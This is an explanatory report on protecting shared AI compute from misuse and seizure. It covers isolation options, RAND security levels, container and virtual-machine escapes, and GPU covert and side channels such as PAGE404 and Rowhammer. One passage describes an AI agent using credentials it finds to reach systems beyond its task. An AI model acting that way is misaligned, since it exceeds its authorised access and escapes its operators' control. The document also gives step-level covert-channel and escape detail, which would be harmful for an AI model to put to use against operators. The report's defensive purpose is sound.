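# Securing shared computing infrastructure against misuse and seizure

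## What shared compute is and how it can be misused or seized

Shared compute is computing hardware that several organisations use at once or in turn, often in a building that none of them runs. The familiar form is cloud computing. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as on-demand network access to "a shared pool of configurable computing resources" that a customer can take up and give back with little effort by the provider. The operator is the organisation that runs the machines, and a tenant is a customer or project whose work runs on machines it shares with others.

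Operators have a strong reason to share AI chips, because the chips are expensive and a single job often cannot use all of one. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a review of how data centres run language models, reports that assigning whole chips to single services leaves capacity unused, because one service may fill a chip's memory while its arithmetic units sit idle, and another may do the reverse. Putting several tenants on the same chip recovers this capacity, but it also means that strangers share hardware, and the review lists leakage of one tenant's prompts to another among the risks.

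### One rented server, from the building up

A server for AI computing may hold eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of accelerator, or AI chip. The server sits in a data centre. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025), a report for the think tank New America, lists five components of any data centre: compute, storage, network, power and cooling. Power and cooling matter for security because the server is useless without either. Guards and locks protect the building, and a locked cage may enclose one customer's racks. The data centre's location also determines which police can enter and which country's army is nearby. According to Lee, about half of the more than 2,500 data centres in the United States were in Northern Virginia, Northern California and Dallas in April 2024, but companies now build new ones, especially for training AI models,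 in more remote places close to power plants.

The server, called the host, runs its own operating system. Its motherboard also holds a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller, which works independently of that operating system and lets administrators switch the server on and off, change how it starts and install firmware remotely. The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) ranks attacks on such low-level components among the most significant threats to an AI data centre, because an attacker there has high privileges and can keep access even after the operating system is reinstalled or the disk is replaced.

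Most tenants work in a virtual machine or a container instead of directly on the host. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel (the core of an operating system), and a program called a hypervisor isolates it from others on the same host. A container is a packaged program that shares the host's kernel with other containers, so its isolation is easier for attackers to break. The operator attaches accelerators to either one, whole or in slices. Fast links connect the GPUs inside a server, and a separate high-speed network connects servers so that thousands of GPUs can train a single model.

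Datasets and model weights usually sit on pooled storage in other racks. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. To use a model, a workload reads the weights from storage, moves them across the network into the host's memory and loads them onto the accelerators, and a thief can try to copy them at any point along the way.

The control plane manages all of this. It creates, moves and stops workloads and controls who may do so. Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, access (logins, incoming requests, data transfers) and management. The management zone is far more valuable to an attacker than a single server, because it can reach all tenants, while one compromised server may expose the work of only a few.

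### Who runs the machines

A public cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services usually owns the hosts, runs the whole control plane, and rents to many tenants, most of whom never meet its staff. GPU rental firms mostly rent out accelerators by the hour, sometimes as whole servers with no hypervisor, and often keep the hardware in someone else's building.

In colocation, several companies put their own machines in one building, and the landlord supplies space, power, cooling and guards. Each company operates its own hosts, and the companies share the building and its cables but not memory or a kernel. A national research supercomputer belongs to a public body or a group of universities. Researchers apply for time with a project proposal, and a program called a scheduler queues their jobs and assigns them to machines that another project may have used an hour before.

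These arrangements can be layered, as when an AI company rents GPUs from a firm that rents its floor space from a colocation landlord. The rental firm has a login to the machines. The landlord does not, but it controls the doors and can cut the power. A tenant who checks only the rental firm misses the risks from the landlord.

### How much computing is at stake

Engineers measure AI computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), single sums or products of the kind that neural networks consist of. A cluster's output follows from four numbers:

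FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The H100, an NVIDIA accelerator, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. If a cluster of 10,000 H100s runs at 40% of that peak for the 86,400 seconds in a day, it does 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy the cluster for about 29 days. An intruder who holds 100 of the chips for a week gets about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

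Utilisation here means the share of peak arithmetic speed that the work achieves, not the share of hours in which a chip is busy, because a busy chip may be waiting for data. An operator's bills normally record chips and hours, which give only an upper limit on the computation performed (8.6 × 10^23 FLOP a day in the example) until somebody estimates utilisation. Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip represents each number, and AI developers have moved towards less precise, faster formats.

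### Misuse

Misuse is using the machines for a purpose that the operator, the law or the rightful tenant forbids. It helps to sort cases by how the person or program gained access.

A customer with a valid account who pays the bills can still train or run something forbidden. This doesn't set off intrusion alarms because the customer has authorized access. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers already hold most of the non-confidential information needed to infer a workload's type, such as large-scale training or inference (running a finished model), and how much computing it has used. Its purpose is harder to infer, because a large training run for a chemistry model looks much the same from outside whether the customer wants to make medicines or poisons.

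An intruder has no right to use the system and gets in with a stolen password or through a software flaw. The aim may be free computing, a tenant's data or a model's weights. Stolen weights are a lasting loss because the thief still has a copy after the machines are returned, and needs little else to profit from it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), lists two requirements, the model's architecture and computing for inference, and puts the cost of that computing at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

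Insiders are employees, contractors or administrators who abuse the access their job gives them. They may work for a tenant or for the operator. An operator's administrator can potentially betray every tenant, whereas a tenant's engineer can betray only one. An intruder with an administrator's password looks like the administrator, so measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as them, as RAND notes.

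The newest case is an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) that acts beyond its task. Its tenant and job are legitimate, but the agent uses its credentials, or others it finds, to reach systems nobody meant it to access. Guo and Tomlinson class autonomous agents as insiders for this reason. The comparison works well for access but less well for deterrence, since dismissal and prosecution, which restrain staff, have no obvious counterpart for a program. The case is different when a human attacker directs an agent at someone else's machines, because the attacker is then an intruder using the agent as a tool.

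### Seizure, and how it differs from denial

Seizure means taking control of machines, or of their control plane, from those entitled to it.

Shared compute can be seized in an orderly way through a legal order. A court or an authority with the necessary powers requires the operator to hand over machines, copy disks or transfer control, and the operator's own staff may carry out the order. The order may name only one tenant even if the hardware holds the work of twenty.

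An attacker can seize a data center by force without its operators' cooperation. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal model weights includes both armed break-in and military takeover. To use the computers, however, the attacker also needs electricity, cooling, working credentials and people who know the system. Without its engineers, a training cluster may be worth little more than its chips.

An attacker can also seize shared compute without entering the building, by capturing the control plane, which is used to create accounts and assign work. The machines keep running and the staff stay in place, but the attacker now controls who uses the machines and for what. This differs from an ordinary intrusion only in degree. A workable test is to call it a seizure when the rightful operator can no longer revoke the intruder's access but the intruder can revoke the operator's.

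Denial stops owners from using their machines without giving the attacker use of them. Guo and Tomlinson describe floods of requests designed to demand heavy computation, and attacks on power and cooling. A drone strike on a data centre has the same kind of effect. It is useful to separate denial from seizure for two practical reasons. First, the remedies can conflict, because a spare copy of the weights in another city protects against denial but gives thieves another copy to steal. Second, an owner may want to use denial against a captor. An operator that can erase its encryption keys, or disable its chips from outside the building, can keep a captor from using what it seized, although the owner still loses it. The mechanism for doing this then becomes a target too, because whoever captures it can shut the owner out.

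### Which protection acts on which risk

Operators rely mainly on isolation (measures that stop one tenant from reading, changing or disrupting another's work), access control and logs. The table lists these protections alongside the risks above.

| Risk | Isolation | Access control | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted customer | Little effect: the misuse stays inside the customer's own space | Can refuse customers who fail a check on identity or purpose | Show how much ran and when, seldom what for |
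| Intruder | Can confine the damage to one tenant | The main barrier | Reveal the entry, if someone reads them |
| Insider | Weak against the operator's administrators, who work beneath it | Narrow rights and a second person's approval help | Deter, unless the insider can edit them |
| AI agent beyond its task | Confines the agent to its workspace while the walls hold | Limits what its credentials open | Useful only if an alert comes as fast as the agent acts |
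| Legal order | May let the authorities take one tenant's data and leave the rest | None against a valid order | Become evidence, including about other tenants |
| Force | None | Doors and guards buy time | Survive if a copy is elsewhere |
| Capture of the control plane | Weak: the captor can reassign or rebuild workloads | The main barrier, until the captor controls it | Help if the captor cannot reach them |
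| Denial | Stops one tenant from starving another; no help in a power cut | Blocks some floods of requests | Help to find the cause |

The lower half of the table is much emptier than the upper half because all three protections depend on an operator that is honest and in control of its own systems. The operator installs the hypervisor, edits the list of accounts and administers the disks that hold the logs. The protections can work well against a malicious tenant, but if the operator is under orders, held at gunpoint or locked out, whoever takes control may gain the same powers.

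Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want their data private, model owners want their weights safe, and operators want protection from malicious tenants. This description fits ordinary business but is incomplete for seizure, because it omits a fourth party that commands the operator.

Tenants can reduce how much they have to trust the operator. They can encrypt stored data with keys that the operator does not hold, but a normal server must decrypt the data to compute on it. Confidential computing addresses this gap with hardware encryption meant to keep a workload's memory unreadable to the operator. Tenants can also send copies of logs to another organisation as events happen and keep backups in a second building. These steps limit what someone who seizes the machines can read or falsify, but they do not keep the tenant's work running on a machine that has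 been switched off.

### Choosing the attacker to defend against

No facility can resist every attacker, so somebody has to decide which attackers are worth paying to defend against. The most developed scale for this decision comes from RAND, whose researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They defined five classes of attack by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each with a benchmark list of measures that should stop the matching class of attack.

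| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, an access log |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders | Ten professionals, several months (insiders have fewer resources but more access) | Up to $1 million | Approval by several people, restricted software interfaces to the weights |
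| SL4 | Leading state-level groups, standard operations | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion | Weight storage on a fully isolated network, eight independent security layers |

The levels are cumulative, and strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. A perfect firewall does not stop a bribed technician. The step to SL4 affects sharing most directly because, according to RAND, a system's critical points can no longer rely on software assurances or general-purpose hardware at that level. A tenant that needs SL4 therefore cannot rely on a hypervisor, which is software, to separate it from other tenants. An operator that wants such a tenant must either raise the shared parts of the facility to SL4 or give the tenant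 its own machines. At the low end of the scale, a university that runs only openly published models has no weights to protect, but its accounts and GPUs are still targets for theft.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". The Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which more than 50 participants, including AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers, are working on a standard for it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) renames the 2024 levels "weight security levels" and adds five parallel levels for the techniques and know-how behind a model, which can leak in a conversation or from a glance at a screen. According to the paper, an organisation may reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the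 more likely target.

The benchmarks are based on expert judgement rather than test results, and the experts disagreed most about the security levels where the stakes are highest. RAND reports near-agreement on SL1 and SL2. Above that, some interviewees thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

RAND's security level scale is of limited use for shared compute because it rates only protection against the theft of weights. It leaves out availability and the misuse of legitimate access, so a site could score well and still be knocked offline by one attack on its substation, or rent to a customer with bad intentions. The scale also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. RAND warns that organisations will find their weights significantly harder to secure than its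 analysis implies in places where intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. A tenant choosing a site therefore needs to know which government can give the operator orders, as well as the site's security level.

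## Separating customers with containers, virtual machines and whole machines

An operator that rents out shared servers must first decide how to separate its tenants' work. It can give each tenant a container, a lightweight virtual machine, a full virtual machine or a whole machine. Each option leaves tenants sharing less than the one before it, and usually costs more.

### The four options

Containers on the same host share a kernel, which gives each container a separate view of files, processes and network connections, called a namespace. These namespaces provide most of the isolation between containers. To break out of a container, an attacker needs only one usable flaw in the kernel or in the privileged software that starts containers. However, *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026), a review of published studies, finds that containers generally start faster than virtual machines,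 fit more workloads on a host and run many programs at close to the speed of the bare machine.

An attacker who compromises the kernel of a full virtual machine controls only that virtual machine, which they already rent. To escape it, they must also compromise the hypervisor or the host software that emulates disks and network cards. On Linux the usual hypervisor is KVM, which is part of the host's kernel. Full virtual machines start more slowly than containers and use memory for an extra operating system per tenant.

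Lightweight virtual machines keep the separate kernel but imitate very few devices, so they start faster and have less code to attack. The best-known program for making them is Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a companion program, the jailer, that confines each virtual machine as a second line of defence in case a user breaks out, and reports a flaw in it.

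A tenant with a whole machine shares no kernel or hypervisor with anyone, but still shares the network, the storage and the control plane. It also inherits whatever the last tenant left behind, which can include altered firmware, so the operator has to check the firmware and wipe the disks and accelerator memory between tenants. Giving each tenant a whole machine also reduces accidental interference. Noor and colleagues warn that tenants on shared hardware slow each other down unpredictably, and that a single faulty computing unit can silently corrupt several tenants' results.

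| Option | What tenants share | What an attacker must break | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Host kernel, start-up tools, network, storage | The kernel or one privileged tool | Very little |
| Lightweight virtual machine | Hypervisor, host kernel, a few imitated devices, network, storage | Host code that serves the guest, then the jailer | Some memory; fewer supported devices |
| Full virtual machine | Hypervisor, host kernel, more imitated devices, network, storage | Host code that serves the guest | An operating system per tenant, slower starts |
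| Whole machine | Network, storage, control plane, leftovers of earlier tenants | One of those | Chips that sit idle when the tenant is not using them |

Idle chips can be the largest cost. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) modelled what one company would pay to run a coding model on its own GPUs instead of buying a commercial service. Shared GPUs cost 40.1% less than the commercial service and reserved GPUs cost 43.8% more, so reserving cost about 2.4 times as much as sharing. The study followed a single developer, who could hardly keep a four-GPU machine busy. The gap would be much smaller for a tenant that trains models around the clock.

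Operators can also run containers inside hardened virtual machines, an approach that the review of containers and virtual machines favours for many shared systems. If each tenant has its own virtual machine, an attacker who escapes from a container is still inside their own virtual machine.

### Flaws in NVIDIA's container software

A container can't normally use a GPU. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a set of programs that run with high privileges on the host, gives it access while the container is starting. This step is risky because some of the container's restrictions are not yet in force and the toolkit has to handle files the tenant supplied.

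The security company Wiz found three serious flaws in the toolkit. Each lets someone who controls a container's image (the package of files the container starts from) take over the host. Red Hat, which distributes the toolkit with its version of Linux, has since listed a comparable flaw, *CVE-2026-24260*.

| Flaw | Kind of error | Severity out of 10 | Toolkit version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
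| CVE-2024-0132 | A gap between checking a file path and using it | 9.0 | 1.16.2, incomplete |
| CVE-2025-23359 | A way around that fix | 8.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | A privileged program takes settings from the tenant's image | 9.0 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | A gap between checking and using, again | 8.5 | 1.19.1 |

NVIDIA released a patch for the 2024 flaw within four weeks of learning of it, but Wiz held back the technical details because the patch did not fully work. The flaw also affected gVisor, a Google product that many operators use to strengthen containers, although on some systems an attacker would have to adjust the steps from there to full control. Operators that attached GPUs through a different mechanism, the Container Device Interface, were not exposed to the 2024 flaw. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, they were still exposed to the 2025 flaw if their toolkit was older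 than version 1.17.5.

AI services that let customers run their own container images on shared GPUs were the most exposed. Wiz found that the 2024 flaw worked at several cloud providers. At some of them, it gave access to an entire cluster shared by several customers and managed by Kubernetes, the most common software for placing containers on machines. A company that ran only its own software was at risk only if someone there started a malicious image from an outside source.

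Wiz's first post says in its title that the 2024 flaw affected "over 35%" of cloud environments, while Trend Micro gives the researchers' estimate as 33%. For the 2025 flaw, The Hacker News (2025) reports Wiz's figure as 37%. These figures are a better measure of how common the toolkit is than of how many tenants a stranger could have stolen data from, since many of those environments will belong to one company that trusts its own containers. Wiz, which belongs to Google, also sells cloud security and so benefits when people worry about such flaws.

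Ashur and Hassan (2025), writing for a rival vendor, drew the opposite lesson in *Understanding the NVIDIAScape (CVE‑2025‑23266) Container Toolkit Vulnerability*, telling readers that their AI workloads were "most likely safe". They point out that the attacker must already be able to run a container on a GPU host, and that the damage stays within one virtual machine if the provider gives each customer a separate one. Both companies have products to sell, but they agree on the value of this separation. Wiz advises treating containers as a weak barrier and putting at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation, behind them.

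### Escapes in 2026

Attackers have already used the weakness of a shared kernel against paying customers. In May 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws that give an ordinary user full control of most major versions of Linux (The Hacker News, 2026). That month, the hosting company Pulsed Media (2026) announced that intruders had used either Dirty Frag or a related flaw, Copy Fail, to compromise 18 of its servers. The breach affected 370 customers, or about 21 per server. Large clouds also had to act quickly, and AWS (2026) scheduled patches for its container services and for SageMaker, its platform for building AI models.

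Researchers also disclosed escapes from virtual machines in 2026. In June Kim published ITScape, the first public escape from a KVM virtual machine on ARM processors. In July he published Januscape, which works on Intel and AMD machines and exploits a flaw that had been in Linux for 16 years. *Januscape Linux flaw*, a University of Michigan notice to its IT staff, lists two conditions for the attack: the attacker needs administrator rights inside the virtual machine, which cloud customers normally have, and the host must allow nested virtualisation (virtual machines inside virtual machines). The attacker can then take over every guest on the host or crash them all. When Ubuntu (2026) described the flaw, the published code could only crash a host, though some reports claimed that a full exploit existed. *Zapscape* (2026), a post on the personal blog The CyberSec Guru, describes another escape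 through the same part of KVM, which Linux developers patched on 21 July.

PwnEscape, which became public in October, uses a flaw in the host's network code, outside KVM itself, so switching off nested virtualisation would not have stopped it. The researcher Paulos Yibelo used it to get from a Firecracker virtual machine to full control of the host. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* notes that he ran Firecracker without its jailer, which operators should not do, and that AWS said its main computing services were unaffected. Vercel, a cloud company whose bug-hunting contest prompted the work, confirmed a leak of host memory on its production systems. The full takeover happened only on the researchers' own machines, and nobody has publicly established any malicious use, according to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*.

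Clubic also reports that the team found the flaw in three days with an automated system built partly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and paid under $700 for the model. That would fit within the $1,000 budget RAND gives to amateur attackers. The people directing the model were not amateurs, so the comparison overstates what amateurs can do for now. Operators should still expect such flaws to be found more often.

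Tenants can't fix any of this from inside their virtual machines. The operator has to patch the host and usually reboot it. OVHcloud, a French provider, has described how it handled an earlier hypervisor flaw. Moving running virtual machines to patched hosts would have spared customers an interruption, but copying them all would have taken far too long, so OVHcloud moved only a few critical machines and rebooted everything else.

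I would still choose a virtual machine over a bare container for tenants who don't trust each other.

Januscape depended on a setting that operators can turn off, and Yibelo's takeover ran without the jailer, whereas Dirty Frag worked on most versions of Linux with their default settings. But the year's record supports RAND's view that software separation alone is not enough for tenants who need protection from leading state groups.

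### How far one escape reaches

If an operator rents each GPU on an eight-GPU host to a different tenant, in containers that share one kernel, a tenant who escapes to the host can reach up to seven others. If the operator divides each GPU into seven slices and rents those separately, the host holds 56 tenants and an escaped tenant can reach up to 55 others. If the host also stores credentials that work on the control plane, that tenant can reach every tenant in the cluster. Wiz describes this route for AI services, in which an attacker breaks out of a container, then uses secrets found on the host against the provider's control systems.

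The same numbers affect how likely a tenant is to have a hostile neighbour. Suppose that one tenant in a thousand is malicious and able to escape, and that the operator places tenants at random. The chance that at least one of *n* others is malicious is

1 − 0.999^n

With seven others this is 0.7%, and with 55 it is 5.4%. In a cluster of 100 such hosts with one tenant per GPU, a tenant has 799 others, and the chance is 55%. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and an attacker who opens many accounts would raise these odds. Even so, the example suggests taking powerful credentials off the hosts first. This uses no computing capacity and cuts a tenant's risk from 55% to 0.7%, provided the attacker has no other way to move between hosts.

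### The network and the storage between machines

Ordinary network traffic passes through the host's kernel, where the operator can filter it. Large training jobs instead use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving the kernel on either side. The usual filters therefore don't apply to this traffic, and even a perfect set of network rules can leave the operator's fastest network unfiltered.

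In *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (2026), Watson, Kawafi and colleagues describe how they separated containers' network traffic on Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer in Bristol. Each group of communicating programs gets a number, and the network switches deliver packets only between programs with the same number. By default, though, containers on one host share access to the network card and have no numbers of their own. The team adopted a modification that ties each number to a container's network namespace, because a program inside the container can't change its namespace but may be able to change its user identity.

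Under this arrangement, jobs that use the fast network still run with broad privileges on the host, which the team says undermines the isolation it was trying to build. Each isolated container also takes one of the three hardware pools available to users on a network card, so only a few containers can share a host.

Storage needs its own barrier, because an attacker with full control of a host can often pretend to be any of its users. If the storage system trusts the host to identify the user, the attacker can get other tenants' files. A safer design gives each tenant separate credentials and encryption keys, and lets each tenant's machines reach only that tenant's storage. Watson and colleagues used encrypted volumes on disks inside the tenant's own machines. This works, but capacity grows only with the number of machines, and they leave large storage shared between tenants to future work.

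### Why supercomputers often do without virtual machines

A research supercomputer may run one simulation on thousands of machines that constantly exchange small messages, so a delay on one machine holds up the others. A hypervisor can add delay and make timing irregular, and it may not support the specialised network cards these systems use. Supercomputer schedulers are also designed for stable hardware assigned to one job at a time, so they work poorly with software that creates and moves workloads on demand.

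The measurements from Bristol give an idea of how much delay separation can add, although they cover containers and not virtual machines. A small message took about 2.22 microseconds between bare machines and 3.11 between Kubernetes containers. Turning on the separation by numbers didn't change the second figure, so the extra delay came from the container's network boundary. A program that sends a million small messages one after another would lose about 0.9 seconds. With large messages, both set-ups reached the network's full 200 gigabits per second, so work that mostly moves big blocks of data would hardly slow down.

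Such sites commonly give whole machines to one job at a time instead of virtualising. The scheduler starts the job under the user's account, assigns it a number on the fast network, and reclaims the machines afterwards. User accounts and file permissions protect the shared storage. This arrangement separates running jobs well, but everyone usually logs in through the same few machines, where a flaw like Dirty Frag could expose many projects at once.

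Projects with sensitive data need stronger separation. The Bristol team reserved a group of machines so that the scheduler could not place ordinary jobs on them, and built a separate Kubernetes cluster on them. One use is a closed environment for medical research, in which the compute machines have no direct connection to the public internet.

### Testing whether the separation holds

The Bristol team's network tests are a good model because they began by showing that communication worked. Two containers with the same number could communicate, first on one host and then across two. The team then changed one number, and the connection failed. It also gave a third container the victim's identifiers and tried to listen in, but this failed too. Without the initial working connection, these failures might only have reflected a setup fault, such as a missing cable.

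An operator can apply the same method more widely, using two test tenants that it controls:

1. Try to reach one tenant from the other over the ordinary network and again over the fast one. Both attempts should fail, and both should succeed when the operator deliberately allows them.
2. Log in to a host as its administrator, as if an escape had already happened, and try every credential stored there. None should open another host, another tenant's storage or the control plane.
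3. From the same position, ask the storage system for the other tenant's files under a false user identity.
4. Leave recognisable data on a machine's disks and in its accelerator memory, return the machine, and look for the data as the next tenant. Compare the firmware with a known good copy.
5. List the versions of the kernel, hypervisor and container toolkit actually running on every host, including hosts that have a patch installed but have not rebooted.
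6. Run one tenant at full load and measure how much the other slows down.

The operator should repeat these tests after every major update, since a new driver or network plug-in can undo a setting without anyone noticing. None of these tests would have detected Januscape during its 16 years in Linux. For flaws that nobody knows about yet, the operator should use a drill to measure how many hours pass between the release of a fix and the reboot of the last host.

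## Sharing one accelerator between customers

Separate virtual machines keep tenants apart on the host's main processor. But if the operator splits one GPU between two of those tenants, they share hardware again, and the hypervisor has little control over what happens inside the chip. Attacks on shared GPUs have so far either read information that leaks from one tenant to another or changed data in the GPU's memory.

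### Three ways to divide a GPU

The simplest method is time-slicing, in which the GPU runs one tenant's program for a moment, then the next tenant's. Each program has its own page tables, which translate the addresses it uses into places in the GPU's memory, so it can't simply read another tenant's data. But the same memory chips can hold every tenant's data, including that of tenants waiting for their turn.

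The GPU can also run several programs side by side using NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), which Noor and colleagues list among the main ways to share an accelerator. MPS leaves less of the chip idle, but the programs compete for caches and memory, and a serious fault in one can stop the others, so it suits programs that belong to one organisation.

Hardware partitions separate tenants best. NVIDIA's version, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), divides one GPU into up to seven partitions. According to the survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), each partition on the H100 has its own memory controllers, paths to memory and section of the large cache, but covert channels between partitions are still possible.

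| Method | What separates tenants | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns (time-slicing) | Page tables | Caches, memory controllers, memory chips, counters, driver |
| Side by side (MPS) | Page tables | The same parts, used at the same time, and the effects of some crashes |
| Hardware partitions (MIG) | Page tables, cache sections, memory controllers, processing units | Some address-translation hardware, some counters, the link to the host, often the driver |

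The driver is the host software that controls the GPU. Tenants in containers all use the same one, whichever method the operator chooses.

### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel leaks information through timing, power use or contention instead of through a permitted output. The attacker measures, for example, how long its own memory requests take while the victim runs its normal work. Operators can use the same kind of signal to monitor their customers.

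In a covert channel, a program inside the victim's workspace deliberately creates delays, which the attacker's program reads as ones and zeros. The attacker must therefore first get code into the victim's workspace, perhaps through a tampered software package or a bribed employee. Such code could normally send the data over the internet instead, so covert channels matter most where the operator has blocked the usual ways of sending data out, as in the medical research environment at Bristol.

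### PAGE404

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) tested partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a 72-core ARM processor and a Hopper-generation GPU in one module. The GPU can read the host's memory directly, but its own memory is faster. The chip therefore counts how often the GPU reads each two-megabyte region of host memory, and after 256 reads the driver moves the 64-kilobyte page in use into GPU memory. The chip has only 256 of these counters, in eight sets of 32, and all partitions share them.

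Each tenant in the experiments had its own partition inside its own container, and both tenants shared one driver. NVIDIA's vGPU software gives each tenant a separate driver, but it doesn't support ARM machines such as the GH200. This setup was the strongest separation available for sharing a GH200.

The covert channel sends one bit at a time:

1. The receiver reads one of its own pages almost 256 times, then pauses.
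2. To send a 1, the sender reads enough other regions to push the receiver's counter out of its set. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The receiver makes the last few reads. If the page moves, the count survived and the bit is 0. If the page stays where it was, the bit is 1.

Neither the sender nor the receiver needs administrator rights. In tests with a random 10,000-bit message, the channel carried about 8,500 bits a second with 1.5% errors. Using two sets of counters at once, it reached 15,500 bits a second with roughly 5% errors. A different channel relied on the shared driver, which takes longer to move the receiver's page when the sender keeps the driver busy. This channel carried 8,100 bits a second with 4% errors but worked in only about half of the runs.

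The team also used both leaks as side channels, training classifiers on recordings of known workloads. It used the counters to distinguish ten small GPU programs with 94% accuracy, after altering the programs to keep their data in ordinary host memory, where the counters would register it. The driver delays worked without such changes. The team used them to identify which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with 94% accuracy, and which of 25 standard processor benchmarks, with up to 89% accuracy, even though the victim wasn't using the GPU in the benchmark test.

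The classifier achieved these rates by choosing only among programs it had already seen, mostly on the same system, whereas a real neighbour could be running anything. When the team trained it on one provider's machines and tested it on another's, accuracy for the 20 models fell to 72%. Guessing would give 5%, so the leak is real, but an attacker should expect results closer to 72% than to the higher rates.

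The team also estimated how many tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. They tested 20 prompts on one small model, the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which handled one request at a time. The prompts were 8 to 18 tokens long and the answers 9 to 128, so the method mainly measured answer length. A busy commercial service handles many requests together, which would make the signal less clear.

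NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers it does not consider them a security issue. It argued that the leak is coarse and that tenants who don't trust each other do not share NVLink, the fast connection between the processor and the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink, because the contention arises in the counters and the driver.

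NVIDIA's argument is reasonable for the side channels, since no experiment recovered the text of a prompt or any part of a model. The team suggests that an attacker could also count a victim's memory accesses to within 5%, but leaves a full attack of this kind to future work. The argument is weaker for the covert channel, because a cooperating sender can transmit any data. Operators shouldn't wait for a patch, since NVIDIA doesn't regard the behavior as a flaw. A complete fix would require changing the hardware to give each partition its own counters.

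The problem extends beyond the GH200. The paper lists earlier leaks between partitions through a shared store of address translations, the links between chips, and the supposedly separate cache sections. Another recent attack, MIGraine, uses delays in handling page faults and works even when each tenant has a separate vGPU.

### What 8,500 bits a second can carry

The time needed to send a secret is its size in bits divided by the channel's speed:

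256 ÷ 8,500 ≈ 0.03 seconds for an encryption key

8 × 10^12 ÷ 8,500 ≈ 9.4 × 10^8 seconds, or about 30 years, for a terabyte of model weights

| Secret | Size | Time at 8,500 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 0.03 seconds |
| Document of 1,000 words | About 48,000 bits | 6 seconds |
| Small model (a billion weights, two bytes each) | 2 gigabytes | 22 days |
| Large model | 1 terabyte | 30 years |

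Errors add a little to these times. At an error rate of 1.5%, a 256-bit key would arrive intact only about 2% of the time. If the sender repeats each bit five times and the receiver takes the majority, the whole key arrives correctly about 99% of the time and takes 0.15 seconds. (This treats every error as an independent flipped bit. The measured rate also includes lost and extra bits, which need a more elaborate code.)

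A terabyte model is therefore safe from this channel, and it would fill several whole chips anyway, leaving no room on them for another customer. But no realistic bandwidth limit protects a key, which passes through the channel in a fraction of a second, and a stolen key may unlock the storage that holds the weights. All of these times assume that the sender already has the secret. An attacker with only a side channel has to infer the secret from the victim's behaviour, which the PAGE404 experiments did not come close to doing.

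### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows of cells. Repeatedly opening one row drains a little charge from the rows beside it, and if this happens often enough before the chip next refreshes them, some bits flip. Attackers have used this effect, called Rowhammer, against ordinary computers for more than a decade. Modern memory chips detect rows that a program opens too often and refresh their neighbours early, but an attacker can overwhelm this defence by also opening many decoy rows.

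In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that clouds also rent out, with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. With error correction switched off, they found only eight flips in four banks (sections of memory). But flipping the top bit of a weight's exponent can multiply that weight by 65,536, and in five image-recognition models a single flip cut accuracy by 56% to 80%. The attacker and the victim took turns using the GPU. The attacker could damage the victim's model but gained no extra privileges.

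In 2026 researchers attacked the GPU's page tables. An attacker who flips the right bit there can use their own program to read and write other users' memory. *GPUBreach*, by Lin, Yan and colleagues, describes how an ordinary user can reach other tenants' GPU memory this way and then gain full control of the host. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack also extracted secret keys from one of NVIDIA's cryptography libraries. Two other teams published similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which gave them control of the host's memory.

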